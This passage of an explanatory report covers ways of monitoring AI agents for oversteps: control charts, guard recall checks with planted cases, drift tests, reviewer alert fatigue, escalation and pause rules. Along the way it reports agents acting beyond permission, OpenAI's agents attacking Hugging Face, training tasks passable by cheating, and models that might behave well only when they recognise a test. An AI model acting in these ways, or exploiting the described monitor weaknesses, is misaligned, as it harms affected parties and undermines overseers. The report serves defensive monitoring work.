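Neuburger and colleagues compared four charts after adjusting each to raise one false alarm in about 14,400 patients. The p-chart is similar to the u-chart but tracks the share of patients with an event. The EWMA chart plots a moving average that gives recent patients more weight. The table shows the average number of patients observed before each chart detected a change in the rate of an event that normally affects 1% of patients.

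| Change in the event rate | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM | g-chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,000 | 990 | 750 | Not detectable |
| 1% to 3% | 600 | 350 | 320 | Not detectable |
| 1% to 0.5% | Not detectable | Not detectable | 1,500 | 2,400 |

The CUSUM was fastest in every row. Still, 750 patients at a rate of 2% means 15 events. An operator who normally has one severe event a month would need over seven months to detect a doubling at the equivalent setting. This is a strong reason to chart near-misses too, and to investigate each severe event instead of waiting for a trend.

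The comparison assumed that the normal rate was known. When a low rate is poorly estimated, charts of the gaps between events are affected less than the CUSUM. The CUSUM is also the hardest of the four charts to explain, because its value isn't a rate. It therefore makes sense to show colleagues a u-chart and use the CUSUM to trigger the alarm.

False alarm rates and detection delays let researchers compare methods as different as these. Some proposed drift measures, such as the one by Hafez and colleagues, have neither figure yet.

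### When events come in clusters

These Poisson calculations assume that one near-miss doesn't make another more likely. Agents often violate this assumption. If a team gives the same badly worded instruction to several scheduled jobs, all may overstep on the same night.

Suppose near-misses always come in groups of four. The daily average is still 8.3, but the variance quadruples and the standard deviation doubles, so the u-chart's limit should be 25.6 instead of 16.9. Five groups in a day are enough to cross the lower limit. This happens by chance on about 6% of days, so the chart raises a false alarm every 17 days instead of every 190. Clustering in the raw blocks would be just as damaging, because detecting a doubling would take over 200 days instead of 53.

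To check for clustering, the operator can divide the variance of the baseline counts by their mean. For Poisson counts, this ratio should be close to 1. If it is much larger, the operator can count each group of related runs as one event to remove some of the excess, and multiply the distance from the center line to the limits by the square root of the ratio to allow for the rest. *Closing the Fluid Gap* found much more variation in its hospital data than standard limits allow for, and switched to a chart that adjusts its limits to the observed variation.

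Drift or weekly cycles during the baseline period increase the variance and widen the control limits, which would then hide the changes the chart is supposed to detect. Benneyan recommends finding the causes of unusual points, then removing the affected data and recalculating the limits, and repeating this process as many times as necessary.

### The agent, the guard or the work

A chart can show that the rate changed, but not why. With base rate $p$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the guard blocks a share

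$$pr + (1-p)f$$

of all calls. An agent that oversteps more often raises $p$. A new version of the guard changes $r$ and $f$. Different work can change all three. For example, auto mode blocked harmless actions far more often on high-impact targets in the test by Ji and colleagues. Confirmed near-misses are less ambiguous because reviewers remove most of the false alarms, but their number still depends on both $p$ and $r$.

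To test whether the guard changed, the operator can run the same stored trajectories through the old and new versions. Because the agent and the work are identical, any difference comes from the guard or from randomness in its decisions. Running the old version twice shows how large the differences due to randomness are.

Suppose the old guard blocks 41 of 10,000 stored calls and the new one blocks 55. Two unrelated samples could easily differ by that much. But if both versions blocked the same 36 calls, the old one alone blocked 5 and the new one alone blocked 19. A split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the two were equally strict. Comparing decisions call by call can therefore reveal a change that the totals don't.

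A replay of older logs may lack information that auto mode's classifier has received since the summer of 2026, such as whether a repository is public. A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a different decision, so only the calls up to the first disagreement in each run are strictly comparable.

A fall in confirmed near-misses may mean that the guard or monitor is missing more of them. If the agent has 10 near-misses a day and recall drops from 83% to 70%, the daily count drops from 8.3 to 7.0 and the agent appears to have improved. The operator can test for this by regularly inserting recorded or constructed oversteps whose correct label is known and counting how many the guard or monitor flags. These cases need a hidden mark so that the operator can leave them out of the real counts, and the reviewers shouldn't know which they are.

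Anthropic planted five transcripts in a day's traffic, which was a useful check that its monitoring worked, but tracking recall over time takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 83% to 73%, a team needs about 265 planted cases before the change and another 265 after it. Reusing the same cases reduces the number needed. Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones, so they are better for detecting a change in recall than for measuring its level, provided they stay equally easy to catch.

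**Separating types of work.** The operator can calculate the rate for each type of task and weight the rates by the mix of tasks in a fixed reference month. In the earlier example of file edits and infrastructure commands, the overall rate rose from 11 to 31 per 10,000 calls only because infrastructure commands became more common, so the adjusted rate stays at 11.

The CUSUM can allow for the mix of tasks directly. For each day, the operator multiplies each task type's baseline rate by the amount of that work and adds the results to get an expected count, $E_t$. The $k$ for detecting a doubling then becomes $1.44E_t$. When $E_t$ is 12, $k$ is about 17, so 14 near-misses no longer raise the sum. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* makes a similar correction for factors including the patients' age and diagnosis, the complexity of the operation, the year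 and the season.

The right alarm threshold also depends on the volume of work. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* uses simulation to set a CUSUM threshold for each hospital, based on how many patients it treats. One hospital's patient numbers grew substantially from one year to the next, so its threshold was probably too low when the alarm went off. Agent deployments can grow much faster than hospitals, so thresholds based on last quarter's traffic may already be out of date.

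A separate chart for each type of work is a good way to find drift that affects only one type, but it leaves little data for each chart. With 20 equally common types, each has about 0.4 near-misses a day. If one type's rate doubles, it takes 18 days to accumulate the 15 events that the CUSUM needed in the hospital comparison. At the same setting, the 20 charts together raise a false alarm about every 17 days. Four or five broad types are usually more practical.

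### Repeating the same tasks

If the tasks and scoring stay fixed, a change in an agent's results across scheduled runs suggests that the agent has changed. Researchers first used this method on chat models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

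GPT-4's drop mostly reflects a change in the June version's default answer rather than a loss of mathematical ability. The June version called about 99% of the test numbers composite (not prime), when only half were. Its accuracy would have been almost perfect on a test of only composites and about 2% on a test of only primes. A fixed test for agents can mislead in the same way. If every task tempts the agent to overstep, an agent that refuses all work gets a perfect score, so the test should include tasks where the correct decision is to go ahead.

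*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months and found that its results shifted between March and April and again between June and July, but were stable in between. This pattern suggests that the shifts came from new versions rather than gradual change. On one reading test, the score fell from 58% to 48% in the first shift.

Models can still change like this under a fixed name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenAI's chat models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used 14 opening prompts, each followed by 20 turns with another model playing the user. In October 2025 they tested the model OpenAI serves as "gpt-5-chat-latest" and compared the results with those of a benchmark that had used the same prompts and model name in August. In August, bad behaviors such as reinforcing a delusion were about ten times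 as frequent as good ones such as pushing back, after weighting by strength. In October, good behaviors were more frequent by a similar factor.

Different teams ran the two tests, so their setups might have differed. But the older GPT-4o's results were about the same in both, which makes a change in the model behind the newer name the likelier explanation. The researchers also found that GPT-4o showed almost twice as much bad behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT app. An operator should therefore test an agent through the same software and settings its users have. The study shows how suddenly a named model can change, but it examined conversation, so it doesn't show how often agents' use of tools changes.

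### A test that measures its own noise

None of these comparisons included an estimate of the smallest change it could have detected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, designed a test that includes one. Its two main parts measure whether a model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require, and whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each part has 30 questions in six wordings. A smaller part has 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another model classifies the answers, and drift is the difference in the share of good answers between two versions of the tested model.

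As a null test, Kaplan had each of 40 model configurations answer all the questions twice, so the true difference between rounds was zero. On the questions about resources, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points in one direction or the other, and the average difference across configurations was 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Without such a test, an operator might mistake an ordinary 3-point difference for drift.

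Kaplan then created drift of known strength by training two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Like planted events, these known doses show whether the test detects a real change. On the questions about resources, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave good answers, but the change had to be about 6.5 to 11 points when answers varied more. On harmful requests, the smallest changes it could detect were 11 to 23 points.

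Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models' answers, and only 2% to 16% from the classifier. Asking more questions therefore improves precision more than using a better classifier, although halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Extra wordings of the same question help less, because the answers tend to agree. Detecting changes in very rare behavior is impractical, since telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Fixed tasks for agents should therefore be tempting enough that the agent oversteps fairly often, even though the resulting rate doesn't measure how often it oversteps in ordinary use.

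The most important result for operators is that reasoning can hide drift. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the model that could reason before answering appeared almost unchanged, with a difference of 1.2 points on the questions about resources. With reasoning switched off, the same model's rate of good answers was 30 points lower. About 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences' worth, hid most of the drift. An operator who later shortens or disables reasoning to save money could expose a change that the scheduled test had missed. Running the fixed tasks both with the usual reasoning setting and with reasoning off would help catch such changes earlier.

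Combining everything into one score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, the overall score barely moved, while the share of good answers to questions about resources fell by about 18 points. Results also vary by server, with the same unmodified model scoring up to about 3 points apart on different machines. If the old version is still available, running it alongside the new one on the same server avoids that problem.

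Kaplan tested two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in chat, after deliberate retraining. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method would detect an unannounced update by a provider or a change in how an agent uses tools. The questions also looked like tests. The most test-like ones showed no less drift than the others, but a model that deliberately behaves well when it recognizes a test could still pass.

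### Finding the change responsible

Once an alarm seems genuine, the operator needs to know what changed and when. A dated log should record changes to the model, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the summarizer, the tools, the guard, users' permission rules and the reviewers' instructions, as well as the arrival of large new customers or kinds of work.

The CUSUM gives a rough date for the start of a rise, which is probably just after the last day the sum was zero. In the worked example that day is day 3, so the operator should first check the log for changes on day 4. A sudden shift in the fixed-task results gives another date to check. If the confirmed near-misses and the fixed-task results both shift within a day of a new system prompt, while the replayed calls and planted events show no change in the guard, the prompt is the most likely cause.

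An alarm that follows a change doesn't prove that the change caused it, especially if the team changes something every few days, because then every alarm will closely follow some change. The effects of overlapping changes, like the three Anthropic made to Claude Code in spring 2026, are especially hard to tell apart. Releasing one change at a time to a randomly chosen half of sessions largely avoids these problems. Both halves then do similar work in the same week under the same guard, so a lasting difference between them almost certainly comes from the change.

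## Alert fatigue and escalation

In the earlier example, a count of confirmed near-misses revealed a doubling within two days. The count works only if reviewers read 408 blocks a day and recognize nearly all of the eight or so real near-misses. People may not stay that attentive when 98% of what they read is a false alarm. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many alerts or approval requests, most of them harmless. Much of the research on it comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about risky drug orders.

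### Overridden drug alerts

If a doctor orders a drug that interacts badly with another the patient takes, the ordering system typically shows a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The rate still seems to be in that range. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts.

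Many alerts deserve to be overridden, so these rates don't show that doctors are careless. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), a thesis that reprints the 2006 review, cites two studies in which 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false positives. In one study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override valid alerts. But 22% of general practitioners in a survey admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes.

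The override rate is a poor measure of alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts. They recommend looking for a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. An agent operator can do this by planting known oversteps among the alerts and tracking the share that reviewers catch, starting in the reviewers' first weeks.

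### Alarms at the bedside

Alarms on hospital equipment show how much harm ignored alerts can do. The Joint Commission warned hospitals about them in April 2013, in *Sentinel Event Alert 50*. The Commission's database contained 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, according to ECRI (2013). Of these, 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. The true numbers were higher, because such events are underreported.

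The Joint Commission estimated that 85% to 99% of medical device alarm signals need no clinical intervention, according to *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety* (Becker's ASC Review). Staff become desensitized to the alarms, or turn them down or off.

An alarm can be valid without requiring intervention, as when a patient's oxygen level drops but recovers within seconds. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a finding that 70.8% of alarms in intensive care were valid and only 15.3% were false. The same distinction is useful for agents. If an agent changes a setting without permission, then notices and changes it back, the alert is correct and the act should be counted as a near-miss, but no one needs to respond immediately.

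### Overload or distrust

People may stop responding to alerts because they have too many to process, or because they have learned that a particular kind of alert is usually wrong. Extra staff would help with overload but wouldn't do much about distrust, since the new reviewers would soon learn not to trust those alerts either.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports on 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The data included about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

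Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. These reductions compound, so two additional reminders per visit correspond to about half the acceptance rate. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance did not detectably vary with a clinician's number of patients or visits.

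The result for repeated reminders fits distrust well, because a reminder that a doctor has already considered and rejected seldom contains anything new. The effect of additional reminders per visit could come from either cause. Ancker and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes because they had no way to check whether a million alerts were useful. The study was also observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

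A randomized trial they cite provides better evidence for overload. Health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text, and each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Distrust could also contribute to the forgetting, but one would expect people with too much to read to forget some of it.

One piece of evidence for distrust is that override rates differ widely between types of alert. At one hospital in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts but 85% of serious interaction alerts. Overload alone should have affected both types about equally. Some doctors even stop noticing a problem. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant who found the hospital's alerts ineffective said, "we don’t rely on those alerts, so there’s no fatigue involved".

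There is less evidence that repetition alone reduces responses to alerts. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and responses peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. Many patients had probably received the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. But in another study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

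Security teams have had similar trouble with alerts about computer attacks. Yang, Iyer and Wang collected 115 million network alerts from one security operations center over four years. The center had 11 known successful attacks in that time, about one for every 10 million alerts. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied how analysts in such centers view their alarms and concluded that alarms that are more meaningful and easier to interpret would reduce burnout and help analysts decide what to do. Their study is qualitative, so it can't show how many real attacks analysts dismiss, but it suggests that the quality of alarms matters as well as their number.

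An operator can plant oversteps to test whether reviewers miss alerts because they are overloaded or because they distrust them. If reviewers miss more of the planted oversteps on busy days, overload is the likelier cause. If they miss just as many on quiet days, and miss most in the categories where false alarms have been most common, the cause is probably distrust.

### People approving an agent's commands

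In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and its guard. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

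The fall from 17% to 5% is close to what Ray and colleagues mean by fatigue, because it is a drop in correct responses from an earlier baseline. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so shorter sessions or regular breaks would at best return them to catching 17%. Perhaps they had already learned from their own work that such prompts are nearly always harmless.

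Adding the human check to auto mode would have helped very little, because people blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Together, the two would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. People also blocked a smaller share of those 116 commands (5%) than of the ones auto mode caught (15%), which suggests that some commands are hard for both people and auto mode to catch.

The size of the gap makes it hard to dismiss, but the study has several weaknesses:

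- Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to show that auto mode was better than manual approval.
- The testers worked in an artificial codebase, where a mistake would have cost them nothing. People might be more careful with their own company's database.
- Each tester met one planted command, so the study can't show whether catching one would have made that person more alert to the next.
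- The commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode did far worse on the ambiguous maintenance tasks of Ji and colleagues.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this study, which matters because a tester who rejected every command would have had a perfect score.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of alert fatigue, since most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't simply accept whatever it proposes. Unlike a permission prompt, though, a plan usually comes before the work starts and describes the work as a whole. Users may reject one because they want a different design, even if they have no safety concerns.

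It might therefore be better to ask users to approve a plan that names the risky steps, such as deleting branches on the shared server, and have the guard stop any action outside the plan. Nobody has shown that users would spot a dangerous step more reliably in a plan than in a prompt, though the same kind of study could test this.

Many users turn off permission prompts, much as nurses silence alarms. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Each unnecessary prompt makes turning them off more tempting, so too many prompts can leave an agent with fewer checks than a moderate number would.

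### Reviewers who dismissed correct flags

Specialists who review flags make mistakes too. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed training environments, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged one, and problems began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

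In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated those only after fixing them.

Anthropic doesn't say how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed or whether fatigue was the reason. Unclear criteria could have caused the same mistakes, and the company's decision to tighten the criteria fits that explanation at least as well as it fits fatigue. The company also expects to work with the people who own the environments to make the flags more precise, which would help reduce distrust of the flags.

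### What reduces fatigue

Most alerts are false mainly because unsafe acts are rare, so the obvious first step is to remove the least useful alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before it retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. The improvement is modest, and part of it is automatic, because removing alerts that everyone overrides lowers the average even if nobody pays more attention to the rest.

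It can also be hard to agree on which alerts to turn off. For one study in her thesis, van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 frequently overridden alerts. She found "limited opportunities for doing it safely", in the words of the chapter's title. An alert that is useless in one department may matter in another. For agents, it may be safer to turn off an alert only for a particular type of task and keep logging the events it would have flagged.

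Ancker and colleagues suggest showing a clinician the same alert for the same patient less often. The case for grouping alerts is even clearer when an agent retries an action. Ten attempts at one forbidden command should produce one alert with a counter, which also matches the rule for counting them as a single event. The alert should reopen if the agent changes its target or method, because otherwise a reviewer who dismissed the first attempt might never see a workaround. The evidence for grouping is indirect, since Ancker and colleagues observed an association with repeated alerts but didn't test removing them.

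**Severity tiers.** In the hospital with the overdose alerts, doctors overrode 53% of the less serious ones, about twice the rate for serious ones. For interaction alerts, the difference was much smaller (93% against 85%). When van der Sijs added severity levels to the alert text, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. Tiers are more likely to help if they change how alerts are handled, so that the top tier pages someone at once, the middle tier goes into a daily queue, and reviewers read only a sample of the lowest.

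The evidence for most of these remedies is thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that single-site studies have shown it is feasible to sort alerts into tiers, require a reason for each override of a serious alert, and use software that learns which alerts to suppress from how each doctor responds. Learned suppression is the riskiest of these for agents, because software trained on the responses of Anthropic's testers would have learned to hide most of the dangerous commands.

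Requiring reviewers to give a reason for dismissing an alert is safer, but the reasons may provide little information. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons for overriding alerts, such as "Will monitor", revealed little about fatigue. A reviewer who dismisses an alert about an agent should have to cite the user's instruction or the policy that authorized the agent's action. This takes longer, but someone else can check the justification.

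### Auditing dismissed alerts

Somebody should also reread a random sample of dismissed alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for drug interaction alerts in primary care, randomly selecting eight overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates. Of these 496 overrides, 338 (68.2%) were appropriate. The other 158 put patients at increased risk of problems such as dangerously low blood pressure. This shows that a simple audit can find many inappropriate dismissals, although the rate doesn't describe typical providers because the study chose those who overrode alerts most often.

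Suppose a second reviewer rereads 20 randomly chosen dismissals a day without knowing who dismissed them or why. If none of the 300 reread over 15 days was a real near-miss, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of wrongful dismissals. With about 400 dismissals a day, a 1% rate would mean four missed near-misses a day, nearly half of the real ones in the example. A small audit can expose careless reviewing quickly, but it can't show that reviewers catch nearly everything. Planted oversteps are more efficient for checking this, since each one tests whether reviewers recognize a real case.

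### Reviewer hours as a budget

If $A$ alerts arrive each day, each takes $m$ minutes to review, and a reviewer can read carefully for $h$ hours a day, the operator needs

$$\frac{A \times m}{60 \times h}$$

reviewers on duty. Take the 408 daily blocks and assume three minutes each. The reading takes 20.4 hours. If each reviewer can manage five hours of careful reading a day, the operator needs 4.1 reviewers, which in practice means five.

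| Source of alerts | Alerts a day | Minutes each | Reading hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, each blocked call read briefly | 408 | 3 | 20.4 | 5 |
| Guard, each blocked call read in context | 408 | 10 | 68 | 14 |
| Transcript monitor from the earlier example | 28 | 10 | 4.7 | 1 |

Rounding down to four reviewers would be a mistake. They could read 400 alerts a day, so even if nobody was ill, the backlog would grow by eight a day and reach 240 after a month. Reviewers who fall behind will be tempted to clear the backlog by reading faster and less carefully.

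The constructed transcript monitor in the last row is much more precise than the guard. It finds about as many real oversteps (eight a day) with a fifteenth of the alerts, so one person can review every alert. The monitor can't replace the guard, but people don't have to read all of the guard's blocks, since most only make the agent retry.

Suppose the operator has only the guard and one reviewer. In five hours, the reviewer can read all 408 blocks for 44 seconds each, or a random 100 of them for three minutes each. The random sample is better for measuring drift. It contains about two real near-misses a day, and multiplying that count by four gives a fair estimate of the total. Detecting a doubling in near-misses takes about four or five days instead of one or two, but the result doesn't depend on snap judgments.

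But a purely random sample would leave most serious cases unread. The reviewer should first read everything in the top tier, then spend the remaining time on a random sample of the rest. The budget should also include the audits. Rereading 20 dismissals takes another hour a day, and if the operator cuts that hour whenever the queue is long, the audits will stop just when reviewers are most likely to make mistakes.

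### Half an hour to show that an alert is false

Some alerts can't wait in a queue. An escalation rule specifies who has to respond, how quickly, and what happens if they can't decide. OpenAI published such a rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It works as follows:

1. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity, such as unauthorized access or data theft.
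2. If a critical security boundary has probably been violated, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
3. If these teams can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring is mandatory when models at least as capable as the company's Sol model undergo reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all tool use.

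The last step matters most because it makes a pause the default when responders are unsure. Without it, they might let the work continue until somebody proved that something was wrong. In June, before the new rule, on-call staff investigated an alert about the agents and advised that stopping the run wasn't required.

The rule is somewhat less strict than press reports suggest. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as required, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for an immediate one. OpenAI itself uses the word "expected", which could leave room for exceptions. The rule also depended on someone answering the page. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI said it was working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody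 responds quickly. It also planned to specify who has authority to pause work and who approves restarting it.

### False stops and late ones

Whether to pause depends on how likely the alert is to be real and on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert is real, $D$ the additional harm if a real problem continues while staff investigate, and $C$ the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is better when $pD > (1-p)C$, or

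$$p > \frac{C}{C + D}.$$

Suppose a needless pause wastes $20,000 of computing and staff time. If an agent might be breaking into another company's systems and could cause another $2 million of harm by continuing, the operator should pause it even if the alert has only about a 1% chance of being real. If the agent might be overwriting somebody's draft, with $500 at stake, the operator should pause it only if the alert is at least 98% likely to be real. This is a good reason to reserve the rule for the most serious alerts.

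The number of such alerts also matters. Suppose one long training run triggers two top-level alerts a week, staff fail to clear a fifth of them in time, and each failure pauses the run for four hours. The run then loses about 83 hours a year, or 1% of its time, which seems acceptable. With 20 alerts a day, it would be paused for 16 hours a day. Managers would soon raise the threshold or press staff to clear alerts faster, so a strict escalation rule will last only if the alerts are precise.

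How much harm a delay does depends on how fast the incident develops. OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour between the system surfacing a problem and the pause. That would probably have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which developed over days. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate knowing what the attack looked like. But an hour is far too long when a single command would have killed processes across 2,000 pods, and only a guard could stop that command in time.

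When a false stop does little harm, it makes sense to stop first and investigate afterward, as Anthropic's classifier for test environments does. But stopping a deployed agent can do harm. An agent stopped while moving customer records to a new database could leave some records in both databases and others in neither. Operators can reduce this harm by withdrawing the agent's riskiest tools first, or by designing long tasks with points where the agent can stop safely.

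The deadline in OpenAI's rule also puts pressure on staff, who can avoid an expensive pause only by concluding within half an hour that the alert is false. Some will probably reach that conclusion too easily, particularly after many false alarms. The operator should therefore have someone outside the team reread every top-level alert within a day or so of staff clearing it. At two alerts a week, this takes very little time.

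## Whether near-misses predict serious incidents

Operators review near-misses partly because they expect them to predict serious incidents. This expectation rests on the common cause hypothesis, the idea that minor and major events come from the same weaknesses. Minor events are far more frequent, so they should appear first. If the hypothesis is right, the rate of near-misses is a leading indicator, a measure that changes early enough for operators to act before serious harm occurs. Otherwise, an operator could halve the number of near-misses without reducing the risk of a serious incident.

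The hypothesis that near-misses predict serious incidents is more plausible when both result from the same kind of mistake. For example, an agent that guesses which cluster job a user meant may delete several jobs that nobody needed before it deletes an important one. But those guesses are poor evidence about whether the agent will publish the company's source code, because that would take a different mistake.

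### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that near-misses predict serious incidents goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reports that Heinrich analyzed about 50,000 incidents. His original data no longer exist, and critics consider his categories too general to replicate.

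Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that minor and serious events share causes. Suppose a warehouse has 300 harmless stumbles on a worn staircase and one explosion in the boiler room. Mending the staircase would not prevent another explosion. Yorio and Moore summarize a similar argument by Fred Manuele, one of Heinrich's best-known critics. He argued that deaths and severe injuries often occur without warning from lesser events, so reducing minor accidents doesn't necessarily reduce severe ones in proportion.

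The ratio also depends on what people have to report. Yorio and Moore's data on American mines include about 149,000 nonfatal injuries but only 22,140 events without injury, so the triangle's base is narrower than its middle. This is because mines have to report a harmless event only if it is a serious kind, such as an unplanned roof fall. An operator of agents could similarly get almost any ratio by changing which acts count as near-misses, so it makes little sense to look for a fixed one.

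### Comparing causes on the railways

Linda Wright tested the hypothesis more directly in a thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002). Wright collected 240 incidents from one British railway company at three levels of severity: injuries and deaths, damage, and near-misses. Wright identified 750 causes, sorted them into 21 types, and compared how common each type was at each level. Only three types differed significantly: knowledge-based errors (mistakes in working out what to do), training, and procedures. Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis qualified support. Safety researchers more often cite a 2004 article by Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf, which appears to use the same data.

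Each type of cause had about 36 entries on average, or about 12 per level of severity, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences. The lack of significant differences is therefore weak evidence that the causes are the same.

*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found matching patterns of causes in accidents and near-misses on Dutch railways, but covered only trains that had passed a red signal. Accidents and near-misses should share causes in such cases, because whether the train hits anything depends largely on where the other trains are. Results for broader categories of incident are mixed. Yorio and Moore cite a study by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found different causes for events of different severity.

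The safest use of near-misses is therefore as warnings of more serious events of the same type. If an agent often deletes the wrong person's jobs without doing harm, the operator should expect a harmful deletion eventually. Those deletions are much weaker evidence of the risk of a data leak.

### Deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next, rather than comparing causes. Their data covered 27,446 mines that were active for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012, and included 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year.

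The table shows how the odds of a death changed with each additional event in the previous year. An odds ratio of 1.10 means the odds were 10% higher.

| Additional event | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after allowing for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
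| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each type of nonfatal event predicted deaths on its own, but much of the effect came from mine size, because larger mines have more incidents of every kind. After adjusting for size, the two types of ordinary injury, which made up 86% of nonfatal events, no longer predicted deaths. Events without injury still did, but only weakly. Doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death about as much as 27 additional events without injury.

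The harmless events that predicted deaths were mostly of kinds that could have killed someone, such as roof falls and fires. This supports counting near-misses by how much harm they could have done. Working days lost to injury also predicted deaths. After Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days had no higher odds.

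However, these results don't show that a rise in near-misses at one mine is a warning. The analysis included sand and gravel pits (46% of the sample) and coal mines, but didn't adjust for the type of mine. A deep coal mine may have many roof falls and a high risk of death every year, while a gravel pit has neither. The incidents would then help identify which mines are dangerous, but an operator tracking drift needs to know when one agent is becoming more dangerous. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also found that less severe incidents can predict deaths in the following year, but with significant caveats.

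### Weighting near-misses as nuclear regulators do

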